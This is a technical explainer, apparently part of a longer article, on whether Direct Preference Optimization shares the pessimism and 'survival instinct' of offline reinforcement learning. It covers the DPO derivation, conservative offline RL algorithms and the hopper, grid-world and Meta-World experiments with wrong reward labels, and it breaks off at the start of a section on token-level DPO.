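# Whether Direct Preference Optimization inherits the problems of pessimistic offline reinforcement learning

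## How Direct Preference Optimization and offline reinforcement learning work

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on preferences. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a human or automated judge preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred responses relative to the rejected ones, using a fixed set of pairs and generating no new responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

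Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from rewards. In offline RL, the learner has only a fixed dataset of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Many offline RL algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning that they give low scores to actions the dataset covers poorly, so that the learner avoids them. With these algorithms, the contents of the dataset and the length of the recorded behaviour can matter more than the reward labels. DPO also learns from a fixed dataset, so it may have the same property, which could be relevant to the tendency of preference-tuned chatbots to give long answers.

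### States, actions, rewards and values

RL usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, which depends only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards over a whole episode.

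For example, a delivery robot's state might be its location in an office building. In the lobby, its two possible actions are to enter the corridor and to take the service lift. Entering the corridor earns no immediate reward, but one more move completes the delivery and earns 10. The lift works one time in seven, and the robot then earns 14 for a fast delivery. Otherwise the lift sticks and the robot earns nothing, so taking the lift earns 2 on average. A policy might choose the corridor with probability 0.9 and the lift with probability 0.1.

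To compare actions whose rewards arrive at different times, RL uses a value function. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. It satisfies a recursive equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and the expectation is over the next state $s'$ and the action $a'$ the policy takes there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the final move out of the corridor has value 10, entering the corridor has value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and taking the lift has value 2. The best policy therefore always enters the corridor. Many RL algorithms start from rough estimates of these values, repeatedly replace each estimate with the right-hand side of the equation, and shift the policy toward the action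 with the highest current estimate.

### The trouble with a fixed dataset

In online RL, an agent alternates between acting and learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline problem as learning the best policy the algorithm can from a fixed set of transitions (state, action, reward, next state), without acting further. An earlier "behaviour policy" produced these transitions.

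Suppose the robot's log holds a thousand trips, all through the corridor. A neural network trained on the log will still output a value for the lift, because it returns a number for any input, but no recorded trip constrains that value. If the network outputs 12 for the lift and 9 for the corridor, the policy switches to the lift. Online, the robot would then encounter a run of stuck lifts that would soon pull the estimate down toward 2, but offline no lift trip ever enters the data, so the estimate stays at 12. The error also spreads backwards through the recursive equation. If the robot's charging station is one move before the lobby, that move receives a value of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of the correct 8.1.

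Levine and colleagues call this use of untried actions in the training targets one of the largest practical obstacles to offline RL. Maximization makes the problem worse, because a policy trained to maximize the estimates will choose whichever action the network overrates most. They reproduce a 2019 experiment in which Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard deep RL algorithm, on fixed data from a simulated running robot. Performance improved at first, then dropped sharply. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the drop, so Levine and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary overfitting.

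Longer trajectories make offline learning harder, even for a policy that only imitates. A single mistake can put the policy in an unfamiliar state, where its usual error rate no longer holds and further mistakes follow. Levine and colleagues consider a policy that is trained on states with perfect action labels and errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in its data. Over $H$ steps, the best available bound on its expected mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the policy could visit states itself and obtain labels there, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, ignoring constants, the bounds are 100 mistakes and one mistake.

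### Pessimism

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) introduces the idea with the simplest case, a bandit problem, which has one state and one decision. Picking the action with the highest average recorded reward fails when an action has very few samples and a lucky average. If one of the thousand logged trips had gone by lift, and the lift had happened to work, the lift's average would be 14 and this method would choose it over the well-documented corridor.

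The pessimistic remedy is to compute a confidence interval for each action and choose by its lower end. One lift trip leaves a lower bound near zero, while 999 corridor trips leave a bound close to 9, so the corridor wins. Write $R(a)$ for the true average reward of an action, $R^-(a)$ for its lower bound, $a^*$ for the best action and $\hat a$ for the chosen one. As long as the intervals hold, Jiang and Xie show that

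$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

The loss from choosing $\hat a$ is thus at most the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the value of the best action, and this bound doesn't depend on errors about other actions. If the best action is rare in the data, the same reasoning guarantees a result nearly as good as any action the data cover well. Building on this argument, researchers have proved theorems that require the data to cover only one good policy rather than every policy.

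With many states and steps, exact confidence intervals are hard to come by, and practical algorithms approximate them in several ways. Some train a collection of value networks and subtract a penalty where the networks disagree, on the expectation that they disagree most about rare actions. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values directly. Its training loss contains an extra term,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

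where $\mu$ is a distribution that concentrates on actions with high estimated values. Minimizing the term pushes those values down and pushes the values of recorded actions up, so an action ends up with a high value only if the data support it. Other algorithms leave the values alone and keep the policy close to the data. They may cap its distance from the behaviour policy, or subtract a multiple of that distance from the reward, which also discourages actions that would lead to larger departures later on.

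A learned policy can stay "close to the data" by matching the behaviour policy's distribution of actions or by staying within its support, the set of actions with more than zero probability. Levine and colleagues show that these two constraints can lead to different policies. Suppose the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random. Every action would then have good coverage, and the learner could safely settle on the best one. A penalty on the distance between the two distributions would still keep the learned policy close to random, whereas a support constraint would let it concentrate on any single action that the behaviour policy sometimes took.

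Pessimism also has drawbacks. When the dataset is small, conservative methods can undervalue good but undersampled actions, and Levine and colleagues suspected in 2020 that excessive pessimism was one of the main factors limiting benchmark results. A related effect is the "survival instinct", the tendency of pessimistic offline RL to prefer behaviour that stays within the data's support over the long run.

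### From preferences to the DPO loss

A language model can be treated as a policy in which the prompt $x$ is the state and the whole response $y$ is the action. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formulation, which makes each exchange a single decision with no later states. The probability the model gives a response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model generates one at a time.

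Nobody observes a numerical reward for a response. Judges only report that they prefer one response, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two by assuming that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the difference in rewards fixes the chance of winning:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

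When two responses have equal rewards, the probability that the first is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first response's reward is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

Given a reward, RLHF looks for a policy that scores well without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same model before preference training:

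$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the new policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the learned reward is accurate and preserves some variety in the output.

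This maximization has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing that product by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper probability distribution:

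$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes the reweighting stronger. For example, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies the relative odds of a response by about 1.35 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 20 when $\beta = 0.1$.

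Computing $\pi^*$ directly is impractical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. When this expression replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry model, the subtraction removes $Z(x)$, and the preference probability depends only on the two policies. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Write $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response:

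$$u_w = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big), \qquad u_l = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta u_w - \beta u_l\big)$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log of a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference policy.

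Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and the log-ratios for one pair are +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The model then gives the preferred response about 7.4 times its reference probability and the rejected response about 0.37 times. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The predicted chance that a judge favours the preferred response is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%, and the loss is −log 0.574, about 0.55. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ this small, large changes in probability produce only a modest predicted preference. Predicting 90% would require a log-ratio difference of about 22.

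Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight scales each step according to how badly the implicit rewards currently order the pair. For the pair above, the weight is $\sigma(-0.3)$, about 0.43, and it shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

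### Three sets of responses

People discussing what DPO "has data on" can easily confuse the responses in the dataset, the responses to which the reference policy assigns nonzero probability (its support), and the responses that the trained model gives.

The dataset is a finite list, often with only two responses for a prompt. The reference policy's support, meaning every response it gives a non-zero probability, is vastly larger. A standard language model gives every possible next token some probability above zero, so its support includes practically every string of text. Rafailov and colleagues assume full support when they prove that implicit rewards can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. Huang and colleagues use the convention that a policy gets the worst possible loss if it puts probability on a response outside the reference support, which excludes almost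 nothing for an ordinary language model. The trained model's own output is a third set, made up of the responses that are still probable enough after training to appear when users sample from the model.

Two models can have nearly the same DPO loss but give very different probabilities to a response missing from the dataset. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B, so C is in the reference policy's support but not in the dataset. One trained model might give A 76%, B 4% and C its original 20%, while another might give A 20%, B 1% and C 79%. In both, A is about twenty times as likely as B, so with $\beta = 0.1$ both have a margin of about 0.3 and nearly the same DPO loss. But the second model mostly produces C, which no judge compared with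 another response, and its KL divergence from the reference is more than twice that of the first (0.91 against 0.40).

The KL penalty would differ between these two models, but the DPO loss has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model in the log-ratios. Training computes those log-ratios only for responses in the dataset. The toy case shows that the loss on this pair would stay the same if probability moved to C, but it does not establish that real training moves it there.

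The responses in the dataset can also come from a model other than the reference policy. The standard recipe samples both responses in each pair from the reference policy, and Huang and colleagues assume this in their analysis, but practitioners often reuse public data instead. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown language model. Because they didn't have that model, they fine-tuned another one on the preferred responses and used it as the reference. They describe this step as a way to reduce the mismatch between the true source of the data and the reference policy. Some mismatch remains, so a response that is common in such a dataset may still be improbable under the reference policy.

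### DPO compared with a reward model and online RL

RLHF starts from the same kind of preference data as DPO and usually has the same KL-penalized objective. It first fits a reward model by maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the language model to increase the score minus the KL penalty. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), this stage also uses the reward model to train a value function alongside the language model. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, a value function or sampling, so its training resembles ordinary supervised learning.

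The RL stage is online only in the sense that the model produces new responses. In the basic procedure no human judges them, and the reward model is still based on the original comparisons. Huang and colleagues therefore class both this kind of RLHF and DPO as offline alignment. In RLHF, the language model may generate an unrecorded response such as C, and the reward model will score it. If the score is too high, training will favour C, much as the robot's policy favoured the overrated lift. This can lead to overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising. DPO never generates or scores C during training, so a mistaken score can't attract the policy to C, but a low score or a measured KL penalty can't push the policy away from it either.

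In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On a task of writing positive film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimization would appear under DPO.

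### The question in precise form

The suspicion that DPO inherits the traits of pessimistic offline RL rests on a formal resemblance between the two. Levine and colleagues describe offline algorithms that compute an improved policy by multiplying the behaviour policy by $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the data. DPO's optimal policy has the same form, with the reference policy in place of the behaviour policy, the reward in place of the value and $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. If a KL penalty makes those algorithms cautious about unfamiliar actions, it might do the same for a language model. Huang and colleagues disagree, arguing that KL regularization is too weak to produce pessimism and that DPO therefore remains open to overoptimization.

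Length also plays a different role in the two methods. In offline RL, a long trajectory contains many decisions, each made in its own state and each with a chance of going outside the data. DPO, as formulated above, makes one decision per prompt, however long the response. Length affects DPO through the log-probability of the response, which is a sum over tokens and so has more terms when the response is longer.

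Does DPO give low implicit rewards to responses that its data cover poorly, so that the trained model avoids them as a pessimistic learner would? If not, do missing responses and response length still affect the trained model in some other way?

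## Experiments with pessimistic offline RL: data support and trajectory length

In ordinary offline RL, pessimism can make the reward labels almost irrelevant. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The true reward gives a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, adds its forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for the force it uses. Li and colleagues made three copies of recorded hopper episodes with wrong rewards: zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs flipped. They trained agents on each version with ATAC, a pessimistic offline RL algorithm, and scored the agents by the true reward.

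The episodes in one hopper dataset averaged 44 on a scale where random behaviour scores about 0 and expert behaviour about 100. A policy that imitated them scored 53, while ATAC scored 85 with the true rewards and between 91 and 94 with each of the wrong ones. The agents with wrong rewards also stayed upright for almost the full 1,000 steps of an episode, compared with 808 for the agent with true rewards and 457 in the data.

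Reward maximization can't explain this. The negated rewards penalize both staying upright and moving forward, so an agent that maximized them should avoid hopping forward. Li and colleagues attribute the result to a bias in the data and a bias in the algorithm, and use a small grid world to separate the two.

### A grid world with lava

The grid is five squares by five, and the agent has 20 steps to reach a key. It can move forward, turn left or turn right. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the key, loses 1 point for touching lava, and loses 0.01 points for every other move. Once at the key, it can stay there without losing more points. The dataset contains 100 copies of an optimal route to the key and 400 copies of a route into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, so the lava episodes are short, while the key episodes last all 20 steps.

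Behaviour cloning copies the most frequent recorded action in each state, so it enters the lava and earns −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) earns 0.92, the best possible return, whether it is given the true rewards or any of the three wrong versions.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. If the data contain action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, its estimated value is

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \text{average of }\big[r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \frac{b}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}}$$

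where $n_h(s,a)$ counts the recorded occurrences, $b$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest estimated value in the next state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such penalties as the reverse of standard practice in online RL, where algorithms add a bonus to uncertain actions to encourage exploration. An action that never occurs in the data receives a floor value, which Li and colleagues set below any return the labels could produce.

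When an episode stops early, the data contain no action from its last state, so that state also gets the floor value. An episode that runs all 20 steps ends with a value of 0. Suppose the floor is −10, and ignore the count penalty, which is unnecessary in this deterministic world. With negated rewards, touching lava gives 1 and reaching the key gives −1. The lava route is worth only about 1 − 10 = −9, while the key route is worth −1 + 0.08 = −0.92, where the 0.08 comes from the eight moves before the key. PEVI therefore goes to the key, even though the reward labels are higher for lava.

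Bad episodes in the data are short, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. Length here means the number of recorded steps, not the length of a text. The algorithm, PEVI, is also biased, because it gives the lowest value to any route on which the data run out and so favours long episodes however they are labelled. Behaviour cloning, which used the same data without pessimism, ended in the lava. Pessimism alone would not have been enough either. If the lava episodes had also run for 20 steps, they too would have ended with a value of 0, and under negated rewards the lava route would have beaten the key route by about 1.2 to −0.9.

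### Staying in support as a constraint

Li and colleagues generalize the example with a theorem. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of states and actions in the data and $\tilde r$ the reward labels, which may be wrong. Define a cost $c_\mu(s,a)$ that equals 1 if $\mu(s,a) = 0$ and 0 otherwise, so the agent pays whenever it leaves the data's support. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

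$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0) \le 0$$

where $V^\pi_f(d_0)$ is the expected total of $f$ when policy $\pi$ starts from the initial states $d_0$. In words, the algorithm looks for the highest labelled reward among the policies that never leave the data.

The algorithms contain no such constraint. The proof relies on a property that Li and colleagues call admissibility. An admissible algorithm produces a policy that does nearly as well as any well-covered alternative under every reward function that matches the labels on the data, including functions that are very low outside the data. One of these functions is $\tilde r - \lambda c_\mu$ with a large $\lambda$, which heavily penalizes each departure from the data, so a policy does well under it only if it rarely departs. Li and colleagues argue that ATAC, a related algorithm called PSPI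 and several others are admissible in problems with finitely many states and actions. Their list does not include Conservative Q-learning (CQL).

The survival instinct differs from simple imitation because its constraint covers the whole trajectory. An agent can take a recorded action at every step and still end up where the data stop, as behaviour cloning did in the grid world.

At least one good policy must satisfy the constraint. Li and colleagues ensure this by assuming single-policy coverage:

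$$\sup_{s,a}\; \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} < \infty$$

$d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is how often the best policy $\pi^*$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The data must contain every state-action pair that the best policy visits, though possibly only a few times. Jiang and Xie point out that covering every policy would require exploratory data, which practitioners may not have.

Single-policy coverage alone does not make the labels redundant. Data from uniformly random actions would cover the best policy along with every bad one, so staying in support would not rule out any of them. Li and colleagues call the additional condition needed positive data bias. For a given set of possible labellings, the data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if every policy that approximately solves the constrained problem under any of those labellings loses at most about $\epsilon$ in true value compared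 with the best policy. When $1/\epsilon$ is large, staying in support is almost enough to do the task well.

Data from an optimal policy have an infinite positive bias, because the only way to remain in the data is to act optimally. Mediocre policies can also produce positively biased data if someone stops recording when things go wrong. For a task of $H$ steps, the data are positively biased if every full-length episode earns a near-optimal return, however bad the shorter episodes are.

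With both conditions in place, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0) - V^{\hat\pi}_r(d_0) \le \epsilon + O(\iota), \qquad \Pr\big(\hat\pi \text{ leaves the support within } H \text{ steps}\big) \le \iota$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\iota$ shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. Li and colleagues describe offline RL as "doubly robust" on this basis: given single-policy coverage, either correct labels or a positive data bias is enough. They acknowledge that the analysis ignores how hard it may be to find a surviving policy in practice.

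### Results across algorithms and datasets

To find out how often wrong labels are harmless, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, have theoretical guarantees of pessimism, and another two, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), are popular in practice. *Implicit Constraint-Aware Off-Policy Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that IQL discounts overly optimistic training targets instead of penalizing actions explicitly. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts actions from past behaviour and a target return, and has no pessimism.

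The first group of tasks came from D4RL, a widely used offline RL benchmark. It included hopper, a two-legged walker (walker2d) and a running robot (halfcheetah). Each robot had datasets of differing quality, such as "medium" data from a mediocre policy and "medium-replay" data from many different policies. These are some of ATAC's scores, averaged over ten training runs:

| Dataset | Recorded episodes | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
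|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| walker2d-expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
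| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The results largely fit the theory. Hopper and walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so longer episodes in the medium datasets tend to have higher scores, and ATAC beats imitation on those datasets with any reward labels. Halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so training with wrong labels does about as well as imitation on the medium data and much worse on the medium-expert data, which mixes good and bad episodes. On walker2d-expert, all five algorithms scored above 100 with every set of labels.

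Other algorithms were less robust. On hopper-expert, IQL fell from 110.3 with the true rewards to 66.7 with zeros and 48.5 with negated rewards. CQL fell from 81.4 to 2.0 on walker2d-medium when zeros replaced the true rewards. The decision transformer's scores hardly changed with the labels on many datasets, staying between 62 and 64 on hopper-medium with all four versions. It doesn't explicitly maximize reward and has no pessimism, so insensitivity to labels is not by itself evidence of a survival instinct.

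Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which hopper and walker2d fall, but only from the datasets with wrong rewards, which complicates the comparison with true rewards. Had they kept these transitions, the data would have included the fallen state, and an agent could have "survived" by lying on the ground. They also ran the algorithms with true rewards and the falls removed. ATAC then scored 88.1 on hopper-medium, slightly above its 84.8 with the falls included, so the deletion may account for part of the apparent advantage of wrong labels. On walker2d-medium, CQL scored 2.1 with true rewards and no falls, almost exactly its score with zero rewards, so its collapse there is not good evidence that wrong labels harm it. Li and colleagues suspect that its training becomes unstable without end-of-episode signals.

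Second, they tuned each algorithm's degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and set of labels, and chose the setting with the best true score. ATAC's penalty settings for hopper-medium differed by a factor of 100 between the zero and negated labels. Someone with only the wrong rewards could not tune this way, so the published scores are closer to what pessimism can achieve than to what a practitioner should expect. They did not tune the decision transformer this way.

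The second group of tasks came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm manipulates objects. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 10 episodes from a scripted policy and 100 from a noisy version of it, then tested the trained agents on new goals. On the peg insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time when trained with true rewards, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 58% for imitation. On another insertion task, hand-insert, replacing the true rewards with zeros reduced ATAC's success rate from 80% to 36%. On the task of picking objects from a bin, ATAC succeeded less often than imitation even with the true rewards (41% against 72%).

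Successful Meta-World episodes are short, since a good robot arm finishes quickly. They still count as long in the theory because Li and colleagues marked success as a final state where the agent can stay forever, whereas failed episodes time out after 500 steps. The original benchmark has no such marker and generally has no positive data bias. The agents trained on wrong rewards therefore got some information about the task from how the recorded episodes ended.

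Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found similar behaviour in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They replaced D4RL rewards with zeros or with the average reward and looked for tasks where performance fell by more than 20%. They tested reward learning only on such tasks, including two mazes, a traffic simulation and halfcheetah with random data, because on other tasks a good score might not depend on the learned reward. Li and colleagues, who learned of this work after submitting their own, say that Shin and colleagues observed the same robustness but did not fully explain it.

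*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later used the three wrong rewards of Li and colleagues to screen datasets. It treats a dataset as unsuitable for evaluating preference-based methods if offline RL performs well on it with wrong rewards. This applies the finding more than it independently tests the theory, and it supports Li and colleagues' recommendation to include runs with wrong rewards in benchmark results.

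### Wider coverage and sensitivity to labels

The medium-replay datasets show that more varied data, which RL researchers usually want, can make an algorithm less robust to wrong rewards. On hopper, replacing the medium data with the more diverse replay data raised ATAC's score with true rewards from 84.8 to 101.5, but lowered its score with negated rewards from 91.5 to 48.1. Diverse data contain more ways to survive, some good and some bad, and the algorithm can tell them apart only by their reward labels.

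Li and colleagues turn this into a rough measure of positive data bias. They subtract the worst score an algorithm achieves with the three wrong rewards from the best achievable score, then divide the best achievable score by the difference. If the best achievable score is 100, ATAC's results give about 100/8.5 ≈ 12 for hopper-medium and 100/51.9 ≈ 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay. The measure depends on the algorithm as well as the data, and scoring requires the true reward.

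These comparisons don't isolate the effect of diversity, because the replay episodes also have a lower mean score (15 instead of 44). A cleaner test would vary the range of behaviour while holding its quality fixed. The theory still predicts the direction of the effect, because adding bad but surviving behaviour to a dataset can only enlarge the set of policies that satisfy the constraint.

### Benefits and harms of the survival instinct

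Li and colleagues present the survival instinct mainly as a source of robustness and safety. If the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay within them, a pessimistic agent should stay there too, without any explicit safety rule. They tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and then ran ATAC and PSPI as usual. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks, while the best specialized safe-RL algorithm for each task did so on seven. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, however, ATAC's cost was roughly three to six times the limit. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

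Robustness to poor labels can also reduce the need for labelling. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that assigning zero reward to unlabelled data and adding them to a labelled dataset often works well. The false zeros introduce a bias, which reweighting the data can reduce. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses pessimism to speed up methods that infer a reward from demonstrations, by keeping the search close to what the demonstrators did.

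The same mechanism becomes a problem when the data are biased against the behaviour the user intends. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward won't then lead to the right behaviour. Suppose the recording rule in the grid world were reversed, so that recording stopped as soon as the agent reached the key, with no marker that it could stay there, while the lava episodes ran for all 20 steps. With correct rewards and a floor of −10, the key route would be worth 0.92 − 10, or about −9.1, and the lava route −1.19, so PEVI would choose the lava. This outcome is consistent with the theorem because the data would lack the steps that the best policy spends at the key, and so would no longer meet the condition of single-policy coverage.

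A harmful bias of this kind is hard to repair through the labels. Li and colleagues give the example of social biases in a dataset, such as those concerning gender or race, which relabelling with a different reward may not easily correct. A developer would have to change which behaviour the dataset contains or where its episodes end. (DPO's loss reacts to labels more directly, since swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses the training step.)

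### Excessive conservatism

Pessimism can undervalue good actions that are rare in the data. Suppose the delivery robot's lift were reliable, working six times in seven and earning 12 on average, against 9 for the corridor. The log holds seven lift trips, six of them successful, and 993 corridor trips. A penalty of $10/\sqrt{n}$ lowers the lift's estimate to 8.2 and the corridor's only to 8.7, so the robot takes the corridor and earns 3 points less per trip on average. The recorded averages were correct, so the loss comes entirely from the penalty.

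This differs from the survival instinct because both routes are in the data and the robot still avoids the better one. More pessimism strengthens both effects. The theorem guarantees that the policy stays in support only if the penalty is large enough, but with a finite dataset the same penalty can make the policy avoid a good action that has few examples.

Value-lowering methods such as CQL control this trade-off with a coefficient on their extra loss term. Li and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. With true rewards on halfcheetah, the best setting was 0.1 for the random, medium and medium-replay data, and 100 for the two datasets that contain expert episodes. Strong pessimism suits expert data, where the recorded actions are already good, but on poor data it can keep the policy close to behaviour it should improve on. A developer who cannot test the agent has no direct way to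 find the right setting.

On the random halfcheetah data, CQL with its smallest coefficient scored 30.7 using the true rewards, while ATAC and PSPI scored 2.2 and 2.6, barely above imitation at 1.9. Excessive conservatism is a plausible cause of the low scores, but these were the best results for ATAC and PSPI across four pessimism settings, so optimization difficulties may also have contributed.

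## Formal comparison: whether DPO contains a pessimistic value estimate

In its usual form, DPO contains no pessimistic value estimate. It doesn't estimate long-run values, and its loss has no term that lowers a response's score for being absent from the data. Its closest link to pessimistic offline RL is the KL penalty in the objective from which its loss is derived.

| | Pessimistic offline RL | DPO |
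|---|---|---|
| What training estimates | The long-run value of each action in each state | The gap between the implicit rewards of two recorded responses |
| Use of later value estimates | Each estimate builds on the estimate for the next state | None |
| Actions missing from the data | A penalty or floor lowers their value | The loss has no term for them |
| What restrains the policy | Low values outside the data, or a penalty on distance from the behaviour policy | The reference policy in the log-ratios |

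Bootstrapping means building one value estimate on a later one. In the grid world, it carried the floor value at the end of the lava route back to the agent's first move. DPO treats the whole response as a single action with nothing after it, so there is no later value to pass back. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call this a reasonable simplification in *The Importance of Online Data*, because the tokens determine every next state.

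The second model in the earlier three-response example shows how the missing term affects unseen actions. That model mostly gives response C, which was never compared, and C's implicit reward is about 0.14, compared with −0.07 for the preferred response A and −0.37 for B. A pessimistic learner would have to score C lowest, but DPO's loss doesn't penalize the model for scoring it highest.

The loss doesn't favour C either. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no explicit gradient signal to raise the probability of good responses that are absent from the comparisons, so their probabilities change only as a side effect of training on other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that if training lowers the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses, the lost probability must go to responses outside the pair. Pessimism would instead move probability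 from those responses to the pair.

### Reading DPO token by token

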